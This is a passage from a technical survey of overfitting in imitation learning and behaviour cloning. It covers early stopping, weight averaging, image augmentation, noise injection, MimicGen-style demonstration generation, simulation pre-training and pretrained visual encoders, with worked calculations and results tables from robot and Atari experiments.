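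On a second set of benchmarks, with 14 tasks and 25 to 100 demonstrations each, average gains were only 1.3 to 4.7 points. For these benchmarks, Bai and colleagues also selected each policy's best checkpoint by its success rate. They then tested a real robot arm, using 25 demonstrations of picking up an object and 50 of putting one in a bowl. Policies with the bottleneck did better on both tasks, but they ran only 10 trials per task.

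Park, Seo and colleagues argue that a bottleneck can't remove a misleading cue that predicts the expert's action well, because such a cue counts as useful information. They tested this with a related method that drops features that reveal little about the expert's action. In Pong with the previous action shown, the method scored 8.2, better than plain cloning but worse than object masking and ordinary dropout (10.2). In Crazy Climber, it was the best of the four methods.

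A targeted penalty, like the one Wen and colleagues used against copying, is a better fit when the researcher knows which cue is misleading. A general bottleneck makes more sense for irrelevant detail that nobody has identified.

### Stopping early

Early stopping also limits how closely a network fits its data. In a simple linear model, gradient descent that starts from zero has fitted a pattern to the fraction

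1 − (1 − ηh)^t

after t updates, where h measures how strongly the pattern affects the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 updates fit 99.5% of a pattern with h = 1, but only 5% of one with h = 0.01. An L2 penalty has a similar effect, since it allows the model to fit only the fraction h / (h + 2λ) of each pattern, however long it trains.

Both methods suppress weak patterns, whether these are accidents of the recordings or details that the task requires. On the chess arm, for example, the policy first learned to touch the king, then to grip and lift it, and finally to place it on the right square. Placement was still improving at the end of the longest runs, so stopping early would have made the most precise part of the task worse.

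Early stopping also needs a signal for when to stop, and held-out loss is a poor one for policies. Held-out accuracy can mislead too. When Park, Seo and colleagues held out five episodes of Pong, the policy's accuracy on them did not follow its game score, so they trained every policy for 1,000 passes over the data.

Measuring success directly avoids this problem, but it takes many trials on a real robot. Testing is easier in Atari, where DQfD could play a few games from each pre-training checkpoint. However, the checkpoint that scores best may not improve the most in later training.

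### Cooling down and averaging

Even success can be a misleading signal if the checkpoints are noisy. Each update uses a small random batch, so the weights keep jumping about instead of settling. Take a single weight θ whose best value is 0. If the loss has curvature h there and the random part of the gradient has variance s², repeated updates with learning rate η give the weight a variance of about

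ηs² / 2h

A lower learning rate makes the weights jump less at each update. A cool-down lowers the learning rate to zero at the end of training, so the weights settle. Weight averaging keeps the learning rate unchanged and averages the weights of many successive versions of the network, so the jumps largely cancel out.

Kripner and Straka tested both on their simulated chess arm with 10,000 demonstrations. They started from a checkpoint at about 148,500 updates and compared several ways of finishing the run, which ended at 165,000.

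| Last 16,500 updates | Success in 1,000 trials |
| --- | --- |
| None | 29% |
| Constant learning rate | 49% |
| Constant learning rate, weights averaged | 57% |
| Learning rate lowered to zero | 60% |

The cool-down raised success by 31 points from the starting checkpoint, but training for the same number of updates at a constant learning rate raised it by 20. The cool-down itself therefore accounts for about 11 points, and weight averaging for about 8. The 3-point difference between the two methods is within the measurement noise, and each method had only one training run.

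The jump from 29% to 49% is probably also mostly noise in the weights, because success went up and down during training at a constant learning rate. Early stopping on these checkpoints would have selected a policy 18 points worse than the run could reach with a cool-down. A researcher comparing two such checkpoints could easily mistake a lucky one for evidence of a better training method.

The cool-down mainly improved grasping and placement, which need the most precision. Small changes in the weights can have an even larger effect when errors accumulate. If a walking robot's movements magnify a deviation by 1% at each step, the deviation grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps.

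In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found this kind of sensitivity in simulated walking robots. They cloned a trained network from 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The error on held-out demonstrations fell smoothly, but the reward swung sharply, sometimes from one update to the next. The swings continued even when every update used new demonstrations, so overfitting could not have been the cause.

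Across 278 variations of the training set-up, changing the network's size or design didn't stop the swings, and neither did standard forms of regularisation. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate did reduce them, but made training much slower or more expensive. Averaging the weights worked about as well with almost no drawbacks. Block and colleagues used an exponential moving average, which updates a second copy of the weights, θ̄, after each training step:

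θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ

With α = 0.999, the copy mostly reflects the last few thousand versions of the network. The agent acts with the copy, while training continues to update the original weights.

Weight averaging was used in supervised learning before it was applied to robots. *EMAgnet* (2026) describes work by Izmailov and colleagues, who averaged weights saved at intervals during training and found that the resulting networks generalised better. Those tests measured predictions on new data, where one output does not affect the next input.

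The results on a real robot are less clear. Cowling compared 11 pairs of policies, one in each pair trained with a moving average of the weights and one without. Action errors within each pair differed by at most 1.5%. Averaging made no difference to success for π0.5 or for diffusion policies trained without the pauses at the start of the demonstrations.

Among the diffusion policies trained on the original recordings, the two with weight averaging started to move in 12 of 20 trials, and the two without it in 2 of 20. Cowling does not credit averaging with the difference, because he trained the paired policies separately and tested them on different days. Four copies of SmolVLA trained on the same data had also differed this much in how often they started to move.

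The learning rate schedule may explain why averaging did so little for the diffusion policies without pauses. Cowling's diffusion policies train with a rate that falls to zero, so their weights barely change near the end of training. Averaging should help most when the rate stays constant, as it did on the chess arm.

None of these studies compares all the methods on the same demonstrations, so the gains can't be ranked. Cool-downs and averaging are the easiest to recommend because they require few extra resources and the researcher doesn't need to know which cues are misleading. They make a policy more reliable but can't supply anything missing from its demonstrations.

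## Data augmentation and synthetic demonstrations

Researchers can enlarge a demonstration dataset without more work from the expert. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the recordings, and a simulator can generate new demonstrations. Both can show the network situations that the original recordings lack, which a weight penalty or a cool-down cannot do. But a new example helps only if it is labeled with the correct action, so the researcher has to know what that action is.

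### When an altered copy is still correct

Let f be a change to the state and g the matching change to the action. For behaviour cloning, the altered copy is valid if an expert who takes action a in state s would take g(a) in f(s). Q-learning needs the values to match as well, for every action:

Q(f(s), g(a)) = Q(s, a)

The rules of Go don't depend on which way the board faces, so a human demonstration stays valid if the board and the move are rotated or reflected together. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's policy network on all eight versions of each position, which are the four rotations and the same four after a reflection. If we number the lines from 1 to 19 in each direction, a quarter turn takes the point (x, y) to (y, 20 − x), so a human move at (4, 3) becomes a move at (3, 16). If the move stayed at (4, 3), seven of the eight versions would be paired with the wrong move.

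One could also build the symmetry into the network, with filters that respond identically to all eight orientations. Silver and colleagues report that this may work in small networks but hurts larger ones, because the filters can no longer detect patterns that face a particular way. Full symmetry reduces a 3 × 3 filter from nine separate weights to three, because the four corners share one weight and the four edges share another. Such a filter can't distinguish a stone on the left from a stone above. Augmentation encourages symmetry in the network's output without constraining individual filters.

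The trained network's outputs are only approximately symmetric, so each time AlphaGo evaluates a position during its search, it picks one of the board's eight orientations at random and then converts the suggested moves back to the original orientation. Over many evaluations, the differences between orientations average out.

Rotating and reflecting a Go position gives eight versions of it, but all eight have the same winner, so they would do little to stop a value network from memorising game outcomes. Silver and colleagues needed new games to reduce this memorisation.

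An Atari screen has few symmetries that data augmentation can use. Flipping a Pong screen upside down also requires swapping up and down in the recorded action. Even then, the score appears upside down at the bottom, so the network can tell flipped screens from real ones and learn the two separately. Flipping the screen left to right puts the agent's paddle on the left, where it never appears in the real game. In games with gravity, such as Montezuma's Revenge, an upside-down character would fall upwards. Rotating an image can also make the recorded reward incorrect, and *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns reward for moving right.

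### Shifting the image

Moving the whole picture by a few pixels is much safer. In Pong, the ball and both paddles move together, so the right action stays the same. DrQ, the image-based agent that Nikishin and colleagues later improved with resets, relies on this. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, describe the procedure. The program pads each 84 × 84 image with four extra pixels on every side, copied from the edge, and cuts out a random 84 × 84 window. It picks a new window every time it draws the state from the replay buffer. (All the images in one state have to shift together, or the ball would seem to change speed.)

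Random shifts can crop each screen to any of 9 × 9 = 81 windows. DQfD makes about 4,306 passes over its Road Runner recordings before it starts to play, so with random shifts it would train on each version of a state only about 53 times. The versions are very similar, but shifting the picture changes the inputs to the network's fully connected layer, which still has to produce the same Q-values. This makes it harder for the network to memorise a screen from the exact values of a few pixels.

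Kostrikov and colleagues first measured the problem in SAC, an agent they trained to control simulated robots from images. They tried image networks with between 220,000 and 2.4 million parameters, and the larger ones did worse. Randomly shifting the images improved performance at every size and made the sizes perform about equally well. After 500,000 steps, the full DrQ method scored at least 95% as high as an agent that received the exact joint positions in five of six tasks. Since that agent needs no visual features, poor visual features had probably been a large part of the difficulty.

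DrQ also uses the shifts to steady its training targets. It makes K shifted copies of the next state and averages their Q-values:

y = r + γ · (1/K) · Σ Q(f_k(s′), a_k)

Here f_k is the k-th shift, and a_k is the action the policy chooses for that copy. If two copies have values of 2.3 and 1.7, the target uses their average, 2.0. The agent then trains the Q-values of M shifted copies of the current state towards this target. Kostrikov and colleagues used K = M = 2. Larger K and M generally gave better results, especially on harder tasks, but needed more computation.

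If the errors in the two values were independent, averaging would halve their variance. Shifted copies share much of their error, so the reduction is smaller. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that DrQ's targets vary less than those of a similar method without averaging, and suggests that this may be why DrQ does better. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the copies share, though. If DQfD's network estimates 2.6 for an action that the player never tried, it will probably estimate about 2.6 for every shifted copy too, and the margin loss would still have to correct this error.

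The Atari experiment is closer to DQfD. Kostrikov and colleagues randomly shifted a DQN agent's input images and slightly changed their brightness, without averaging the targets. Like DQfD, the agent used double Q-learning, ten-step targets and two output streams. It learned from 100,000 transitions of its own play, a little under two hours. The augmentation raised the average score in 24 of 26 games, including Pong, from −19.4 to −8.5, and Road Runner, from 1,492 to 8,895. The median score, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human is 1, rose from 0.058 to 0.268.

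Augmentation also makes it safer to reuse data. When Kostrikov and colleagues replaced one large batch per step with four small ones, the agent without augmentation got worse on some tasks, while DrQ improved. DQfD's pre-training reuses its data far more heavily, but its recordings come from one skilled player. None of these experiments included demonstrations, so they don't show whether the benefit extends to DQfD.

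Shifts may not work by preventing overfitting. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) points out that the camera in these robot tasks moves with the robot, so learning to handle a shifted view doesn't help the agent. In one running task, an agent without shifts never made steady progress. Another agent trained with shifts for 500,000 steps and did slightly better after it stopped using them. The paper concludes that shifts mainly counteract instability early in training. If so, DQfD would need them most during pre-training.

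Random shifts improve behaviour cloning on robot tasks. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on human demonstrations with and without the shifts. Without them, success fell by a relative 47% on the task of putting a square nut on a peg and 35% on the two-armed hammer task. A real arm trained on 200 demonstrations of moving a can between bins succeeded in 22 of 30 trials with shifts and 8 of 30 without. These policies have no Q-values or bootstrapped targets, so the benefit of random shifts can't come only from steadier targets.

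Shifting the image is valid for a robot only if its actions are relative to what the camera shows. If an 84-pixel-wide image covers 50 cm of table, a four-pixel shift changes every object's apparent position by about 2.4 cm. A recorded action that gives the gripper's absolute position is then wrong by that distance. Mandlekar and colleagues' policies output a movement from the gripper's current position, which remains correct if the policy uses the distance between gripper and object in the image. However, the joint readings do not shift, so they can still be inconsistent with the image.

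Random shifts make it harder for the network to memorise exact pixels, but they don't address most other causes of overfitting. The network can still read the score in Pong and infer the last action from the four images, and use both as shortcuts. Every shifted copy also comes from a state the expert visited, so none shows how to recover from a mistake.

### Replacing parts of the image

A policy can also memorise the scene around the task, such as the colour of the table. To prevent this, a program can blend the recorded images with unrelated pictures, but it risks hiding the object that the robot has to grasp. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, let the policy's own network determine which pixels to protect. For each pixel, they calculate how strongly it affects the network's visual features.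 This number, the saliency s, lies between 0 and 1. The new pixel is

s · (recorded pixel) + (1 − s) · (unrelated pixel)

They cap s at 0.8, so even the most important parts of the image change a little, while a pixel with a saliency of 0.1 almost disappears. They apply this to half of each training batch and use about 6,000 unrelated images, mostly photographs.

They then changed the scene and measured how far the success rate fell below that of a policy trained with random crops and tested in the original scene. The table gives the average drop in percentage points over four simulated tasks and three types of policy. All the methods include random crops.

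| Change to the scene | Random crops only | With colour changes | With uniform blending | With saliency-guided blending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighting | 39 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Lighting and shadows | 56 | 33 | 9 | 5 |
| Extra objects | 48 | 46 | 22 | 10 |
| Background | 72 | 64 | 26 | 19 |

Random crops did little to protect against changes in the scene. Uniform blending provided most of the improvement, and saliency added a smaller gain. On a real robot, scene changes lowered performance by an average of 71 points with crops alone, 18 with uniform blending and 5 with saliency. That test used a single pick-and-place task, with 20 trials per measurement.

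Saliency-guided blending preserves the features a network relies on, even when those features are misleading. If a Pong network recognises its recordings by the score, the score will have high saliency, and the program will protect it. Object masking avoids this problem because it hides objects at random, whether or not the network relies on them. Saliency-guided blending is therefore better suited to cluttered backgrounds than to misleading cues already in use.

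Blending can also make reinforcement learning harder. In *DeGuV*, Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) argue that strong augmentation increases the variety of images the agent must learn from, which slows training and can destabilise it. Their agent uses depth-camera readings, which do not change with colour or brightness, to black out pixels that don't matter for the task. DQfD could not use this method because Atari screens have no depth data.

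Background changes matter a lot for a robot that moves to another room, but much less for an Atari agent, which plays the same game that the human recorded.

### Noise while the expert acts

Good demonstrations lack examples of recovering from errors. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) creates them by adding random noise to each command a person gives the robot before the robot carries it out. The robot drifts off course, and the person has to steer it back. The recording pairs each state with the command the person intended, without the noise, so it contains correct actions for states that a smooth demonstration would never reach.

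The noise works best if it resembles the clone's own mistakes, which are unknown until the clone has been trained. Laskey and colleagues therefore work in rounds. They record some noisy demonstrations, train a clone and measure how its actions differ from the expert's. If the clone errs mainly in one joint, the next round adds most of the noise to that joint. They also scale the noise to match the total error they expect from the finished policy.

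Suppose the cloned policy's errors have variances of 0.04 in one joint and 0.01 in another. Over 100 steps, noise with these variances gives an expected total squared deviation of 100 × (0.04 + 0.01) = 5. A practitioner who expects the finished policy's total to be 2.5 would halve both variances.

A bound explains why the noise should match the mistakes. If the error at each step lies between 0 and 1, the clone's total error over T steps when it acts differs from its total error on the noisy demonstrations by at most

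T · √(D / 2)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the clone's episodes differ from the noisy demonstrations. Noise that imitates the clone's mistakes makes D smaller. The theory assumes that the disturbance doesn't change how the expert acts, which may not hold for people. Noise also brings no benefit when the clone can reproduce the expert perfectly and has enough data, but few demonstration datasets come close to that.

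On simulated walking robots, the method performed as well as DAgger, which asks the expert to label states that the learner reaches. For a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. When four people used the method to teach a real robot to reach an object behind clutter, the robot performed 62% better on average than with ordinary behaviour cloning.

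Injected noise addresses distribution shift more directly than any change to the images. It may also discourage copying, because the robot's last movement no longer matches what the expert intended. But it doesn't hide a score display or add much variety in scenes and objects, and it can't improve an existing dataset because it requires new recordings. It would also work imperfectly in Atari, because a person takes about a quarter of a second to react, or roughly four of the agent's decisions. The first few labels after each disturbance would therefore record what the player intended before noticing it.

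### Noisy copies of recorded states

Adding noise to the states after recording takes much less work. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, did this at the start of training for walking robots. They copied each recorded state several times, added random noise to the copies and gave them all the original action. They note that this covers a wider range of states but doesn't show the policy how to recover.

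A car in a lane illustrates the difference. Let x be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and suppose the expert steers back by −kx. A noisy copy places the car at x + ε but keeps the action −kx, which is correct for x and wrong for x + ε. If a linear policy w · x trains on such copies, with noise of variance σ², its average squared error is

E[(w + k)² x²] + σ²w²

The second term is an L2 penalty on w. With v as the variance of x, and x averaging zero, the best policy is

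w = −k · v / (v + σ²)

If the expert usually stays within about 5 cm of the centre (v = 25) and the noise is about 10 cm (σ² = 100), then w = −k/5, so the policy corrects only a fifth as strongly as the expert. If Laskey's method had pushed the car off centre while the expert was driving, the expert would have steered back by the right amount, and the policy could have learned w = −k.

Noisy copies of demonstrations can still be useful as a targeted penalty. An ordinary L2 penalty may favour a misleading input because its values are large. A researcher who suspects a policy relies too much on joint speeds could add noise to the speeds alone, which would penalise reliance on them without weakening the response to the object's position.

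The noise has to affect every input that identifies the original state. When Liu and colleagues trained policies on depth images, the noisy copies of a state could share the same clean images, so a network could recognise the image and ignore the altered joint readings. They reduced this problem by randomly blanking the images in part of the training batch.

Later in training, a planner searched in the simulator for good actions from states that came up during training. The policy learned how to recover from those actions instead of relying on noisy copies of the demonstrations. This search was possible because a simulator can test many actions from the same state.

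### Recombining parts of a few demonstrations

A robot that has seen a cup in ten places may fail when the cup stands in an eleventh. MimicGen, a system from 2023, creates demonstrations for new places from a few human recordings. *MESA* (2026), which uses MimicGen to build training data, explains how it works. MimicGen cuts each recording into segments, each tied to one object. A segment might cover reaching for the cup, and the next one placing it on a shelf. It then stores the gripper's motion relative to the object:

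T_rel = T_object⁻¹ · T_gripper

Each T is a pose, meaning a position and an orientation in space. When the object has a new pose T̃_object, the gripper should go to

T̃_gripper = T̃_object · T_rel

Suppose that in the recording, viewed from above, the cup is at (30, 10) and the gripper is at (30, 5), in centimetres. In the new demonstration, the cup is at (40, 20) and rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. The gripper's offset from the cup, (0, −5), rotates with it to (5, 0), so the gripper goes to (45, 20). MimicGen repeats this calculation for every moment of every segment and joins the segments in their original order.

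This augmentation relies on symmetry, as rotating a Go board does, but here the symmetry is only approximate. The new position may be out of the arm's reach, or something may be in the way, so many attempts fail. When *MESA* collected 1,125 human demonstrations for 80 tasks, it filtered out tasks in which fewer than 10% of generated attempts succeeded.

Keeping only successful attempts can distort the data. Suppose attempts succeed 60% of the time when the cup is close and 10% of the time when it is far away. If the program tries both equally often, six out of seven of the demonstrations it keeps will have the cup close by, leaving the policy with much less training data for the harder case.

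MimicGen mainly fixes sparse coverage of object positions, which causes a policy that replays its nearest recording to miss the object. It also makes recordings harder for the policy to identify from the object's position. But all the demonstrations it generates from one recording share the demonstrator's way of grasping, including any pauses and clumsy movements, and they contain recoveries only if the original did. A thousand demonstrations generated from one recording are therefore far less useful than a thousand separate human attempts.

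*DemoStream* (2026) suggests that planned motions can be better than recombined ones. It generates demonstrations with a motion planner, without annotated human recordings. In its own comparison with the default version of MimicGen in a popular simulator, about 93% of the planner's attempts succeeded, compared with 35% of MimicGen's. Policies trained on the planner's demonstrations succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 34% for policies trained on MimicGen's, which were more than twice as long. Shorter demonstrations give a policy fewer steps in which to make a mistake, which could explain part of the gap.

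Newer systems extend the idea to more complex robots and harder tasks. DexMimicGen (2025) generates data for two-handed manipulation, and HumanoidMimicGen (2026) does so for humanoids that walk while handling objects. DynaMimicGen (2026) and DynaForge (2026) deal with dynamic tasks.

Other methods try to reduce the human's part further. *OneDemo* (2026) combines data generation and policy learning from a single demonstration. *Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models* (2026) presents Real2Gen, a system that starts from one recording of a person doing the task by hand. Real2Gen uses the recording to set up a simulated scene, places the objects at random, and has a scripted expert provide all the actions a simulated robot needs to carry out the task.

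None of these methods transfers easily to DQfD. They need object positions and a way to move the agent to a chosen place, whereas DQfD has only screen images and joystick actions.

### Learning in simulation before the real task

A scripted expert can generate demonstrations without human recordings. Kripner and Straka wrote one for their simulated chess arm and made it imperfect on purpose, because a planner that always moved the same way would give the policy too little variety. The script starts with an inaccurate estimate of the king's position, then detects and corrects the remaining error after a delay, repeating this until the arm is close enough. If the arm misses the king, it opens the gripper and tries again. The demonstrations therefore include recoveries and differ in speed and errors.

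They trained π0.5 on 10,000 of these demonstrations and then fine-tuned it on 259 successful moves that a person had recorded with a real arm, about half an hour of motion. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original π0.5 on the same recordings. The table shows the number of successes in 25 trials with the real arm.

| Real demonstrations | Updates on real data | With simulated training | Without |
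| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 2,000 | 7 | 0 |
| 128 | 45,000 | 18 | 2 |
| 256 | 15,000 | 14 | 5 |
| 256 | 45,000 | 14 | 10 |
| 256 | 75,000 | 17 | 10 |

With 128 real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 18 of 25 trials after training in simulation and in only 2 of 25 without it. Allowing for chance, the true success rate is likely between 52% and 86% with simulation training and between 2% and 25% without it, so luck can't explain the difference. With 256 demonstrations, the gap between 14 and 10 successes could easily be chance. Kripner and Straka trained each policy only once, which adds uncertainty.

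The failures suggest that simulation taught the policy to find a named square and reach it. With 32 real demonstrations, the arm touched the king in all 25 trials after simulated training, but in just 6 trials without it. This skill is hard to learn from 32 recordings of a board with 4,032 possible moves. Some of the benefit may have come from practice with this type of arm, which the original π0.5 had never controlled. A comparison with simulated training on a different task would separate the two effects.

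Simulated demonstrations are only as valid as the simulator is accurate. Kripner and Straka's simulator reproduces the cameras, the board and the motors, but not the bending of the plastic arm, which can move the gripper by up to 2 cm. An error of a few millimetres can topple the king, so actions that work in simulation may fail on the real arm. The real demonstrations can correct for this, and because the policy also learns from simulated ones, it no longer has to learn the whole task from the real ones.

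The number of demonstrations was no longer a serious constraint in simulation, but Kripner and Straka's policy still failed in 36% of simulated trials, even though it was trained and tested in the same simulator. In a slightly shorter run on the same 10,000 demonstrations, a king was toppled in about a third of all trials. The policy was still improving when training ended, so longer training might have prevented some of these failures.

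## Representations learned from other data

Training in simulation reduced the number of real demonstrations that Kripner and Straka's chess robot needed, but someone first had to build a simulator of the same task. A network can also learn its visual features from data that doesn't show the task, such as photographs, videos of people or recordings of other robots. The few demonstrations then only have to teach it which actions go with which features.

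Learning representations from other data could greatly reduce overfitting, because most of a network's weights are in the layers that compute features. In DQN's network for 18 actions, the output layer has only 9,234 of the 1.7 million weights. If the other layers were trained on other data and then kept fixed, the 17,719 transitions in the Pong recordings would provide almost two examples per trainable weight, instead of one for every 96 weights. But the network could then use only the features it had learned from the other data. A network trained on photographs, for example, may not represent the position of a ball a few pixels wide.

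### Frozen, fine-tuned and self-supervised encoders

The encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into features. A frozen encoder keeps its pretrained weights, and the demonstrations train only the layers after it. Fine-tuning starts from the same weights but updates them on the demonstrations. This can add features that pretraining missed, but it also lets the encoder memorise the demonstrations.

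A third option is to train the encoder with a self-supervised loss, which uses images without action labels. Researchers can apply this loss to the demonstration frames, either before or during behaviour cloning, so it requires no outside data.

One widely used self-supervised loss is InfoNCE, a contrastive loss. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Visual Robotic Control Efficiently with Contrastive Pre-training and Data Augmentation*, used it to prepare a robot's encoder. For each of the K images in a batch, the program makes two random crops. The encoder turns the first crop of image i into features q_i, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the second into k_i. The loss for image i is

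L_i = −log [ exp(q_iᵀ W k_i) / Σ_j exp(q_iᵀ W k_j) ]

The sum runs over all K images, and W is a matrix that is trained with the encoder and discarded afterwards. The loss trains the network to identify which of the K second crops comes from the same image as a given first crop. With three images and equal scores, the correct crop has a probability of 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If training raises the matching score to 2 while the other two are 0 and −1, the probability rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17.

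Anything that tells images apart lowers this loss, whether or not it matters for the task. In a batch of 32 screens from DQfD's Pong recordings, only about one of the other 31 would show the same score, so an encoder could match most crops just by reading the digits. The loss might then strengthen the very shortcut that harms cloned Pong policies. (Crops that often cut off the score would help.)

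Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, saw something similar in the platform game CoinRun. Their contrastive encoder responded mainly to the shape of the background, which changes quickly as the character moves, and much less to obstacles and gold. In a task with an almost constant background, it responded to the moving objects instead.

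### Two successes with few demonstrations

The experiments of Zhan and colleagues are the closest here to DQfD, because their agent also starts with demonstrations in its replay buffer and then practises. A person recorded ten demonstrations per task with a game controller. The encoder trained on frames from these demonstrations with the contrastive loss for about a minute, and the robot arm then practised using reinforcement learning on randomly cropped images. After an average of 30 minutes of practice, the final policies succeeded in 174 of 180 trials across six tasks, including opening a drawer and flipping a switch.

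Without the contrastive stage, the real robot succeeded only once in an hour of practice. An agent without demonstrations never learned a simulated pick-and-place task, and one without random crops failed even at simple reaching. Behaviour cloning on the same ten demonstrations failed at the harder tasks. Each comparison covers only one or a few tasks, but together they suggest that ten demonstrations can be enough to prepare an encoder for reinforcement learning, even when they are too few for cloning.

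In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021) took an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on the frames of 71 demonstrations of opening cabinet doors. For this further training they used BYOL, a self-supervised loss. One copy of the encoder learns to predict the features that a slowly updated copy computes from another altered version of the same image, without comparing different images.

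In place of a policy network, they used a lookup with weighted averaging, much like the one that Grachev and colleagues built later. If e stands for the new image's features, and e_i and a_i for the features and actions of the k closest stored frames, the output is

â = Σ exp(−‖e − e_i‖) · a_i / Σ exp(−‖e − e_i‖)

A frame at distance 1 therefore counts 2.7 times as much as a frame at distance 2. The table compares this lookup with other ways of using the same demonstrations in 30 trials on the cabinets from the recordings. All four methods started from the ImageNet encoder.

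| Method | Handle grasped | Door opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning, whole network fine-tuned | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet features, lookup | 6 | 0 |
| Self-supervised features, frozen, behaviour cloning | 17 | 16 |
| Self-supervised features, frozen, lookup | 24 | 24 |

The two lookup policies differ only in the self-supervised stage, which raised the number of opened doors from 0 to 24. Features learned from photographs were thus not enough, and the policy also needed features learned from the demonstration frames. Self-supervision lowered action error on held-out demonstrations by only 6%, so that measure barely reflected the improvement in opening doors.

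Freezing the representation may also have helped, since behaviour cloning never opened a door when it trained the whole network. But the frozen version also had the self-supervised stage, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. When Pari and colleagues covered the handle and the signs on one cabinet, the lookup policy still succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and the cloned policy in 1.

### What augmentation achieves alone

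A self-supervised stage takes extra work, so it is worth adding only if it beats the simpler method of altering the images during behaviour cloning. Chen, Toyer and colleagues tested whether it does on ten simulated tasks with five self-supervised losses. Two of the losses were contrastive, and the others trained the encoder to rebuild the image, predict the next image or work out which action connected two images. The table shows average scores for five of the tasks, with contrastive pre-training in the last column.

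| Task | Plain cloning | With altered images | With pre-training as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 452 | 874 | 907 |
| Fruitbot, new levels | 2.2 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| Miner, new levels | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| MatchRegions | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Finger Spin | 940 | 730 | 726 |

Image augmentation accounted for almost all of the gain. None of the five losses improved on it consistently, and some reduced performance when the network trained on them and behaviour cloning at the same time. In one task, a contrastive loss that matched each frame with the next cut the score from 0.80 to 0.02. Augmentation also failed in Finger Spin, where the right action depends on an object's angle, so rotating the image can make the recorded action wrong.

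Chen, Toyer and colleagues suggest that self-supervised losses favour large visual differences, whereas actions often depend on small ones. A change of a few degrees in an agent's heading can turn the right action from left to right while the image looks almost the same. Large differences may be more useful for predicting future reward. In CoinRun, one encoder's features grouped screens by expected reward much better than by action. Such features would suit DQfD, which learns Q-values, but the evidence is only a plot of seven demonstrations. Pre-training also brought little benefit to a second imitation method, whose network scores behaviour somewhat like a reward function.

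In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) compared three frozen encoders, pretrained on outside data, with a small convolutional network trained from scratch. With 100 demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, the small network succeeded 22% of the time, and adding random image shifts raised this to 75%. The best frozen encoder reached 81%. On a second task, moving a ball, the small network succeeded 17% of the time without shifts and 51% with them, while the best frozen encoder reached 48%. Without the shifts, the best frozen encoder would have appeared far better than the small network on both tasks.

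On a real arm with 20 demonstrations of picking up an object, the small network with shifts succeeded in 55% of trials and the best frozen encoder in 35%. The small network did better even though the comparison favours pretraining, since Hansen and colleagues report the best of the three encoders for each task.

On five simulated control tasks, frozen encoders did slightly better than the other approach with 10 demonstrations and worse with 100. Both approaches got much worse with fewer demonstrations, which suggests that learning which actions to take was a bigger obstacle than learning visual features. These tasks have plain, unchanging scenes, so good visual features may matter more in other tasks.

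### How fine-tuning damages borrowed features

Freezing an encoder prevents any harm or benefit from fine-tuning. Hansen and colleagues measured both effects on the simulated hand, again with 100 demonstrations.

| Encoder and its original data | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with image shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PVR, photographs | 52.9% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| MVP, images of people handling objects | 44.0% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
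| R3M, first-person video | 64.0% | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| Small network, random start | – | 19.4% | 63.1% |

Fine-tuning without image shifts lowered the scores of all three pretrained networks, although the drop for PVR is within the noise. With shifts, R3M did far better than either its frozen version or the small network. Pretrained features can therefore help even with 100 demonstrations, provided that something limits memorisation during fine-tuning. MVP, a vision transformer, got worse with or without shifts. Vision transformers are harder to fine-tune than the convolutional networks in PVR and R3M.

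Larger robot models lose features too. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared the robot model OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built from. They asked OpenVLA to put a carrot on the board that showed a named symbol, and asked the original model where that board was. OpenVLA did worse on nearly every kind of symbol, especially traffic signs, arrows and weather icons. It matched the original only on colours, probably because colours matter in robot data.

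Some of that gap may come from the difference between answering a question and moving an arm, though Kachaev and colleagues chose an object that the robot could always grasp. They also plotted the two models' features for cups, bottles and knives. The features formed separate clusters in the original model but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FiberTune*, explain how this can happen without any error in the actions. Let r be the features, and let J hold the slopes of the policy's output with respect to each feature. A small change Δr in the features changes the action by about J · Δr. If J · Δr = 0, the action stays the same, so the loss does too. For example, suppose a policy has one feature for a block's position and one for its colour, and computes its movement as

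action = 2 · (position) + 0 · (colour)

Training corrects any error in the position feature, but the colour feature can disappear without raising the loss. The policy would fail only later, when an instruction depended on colour. A small dataset probably makes this worse, because fewer of the distinctions in it affect the action.

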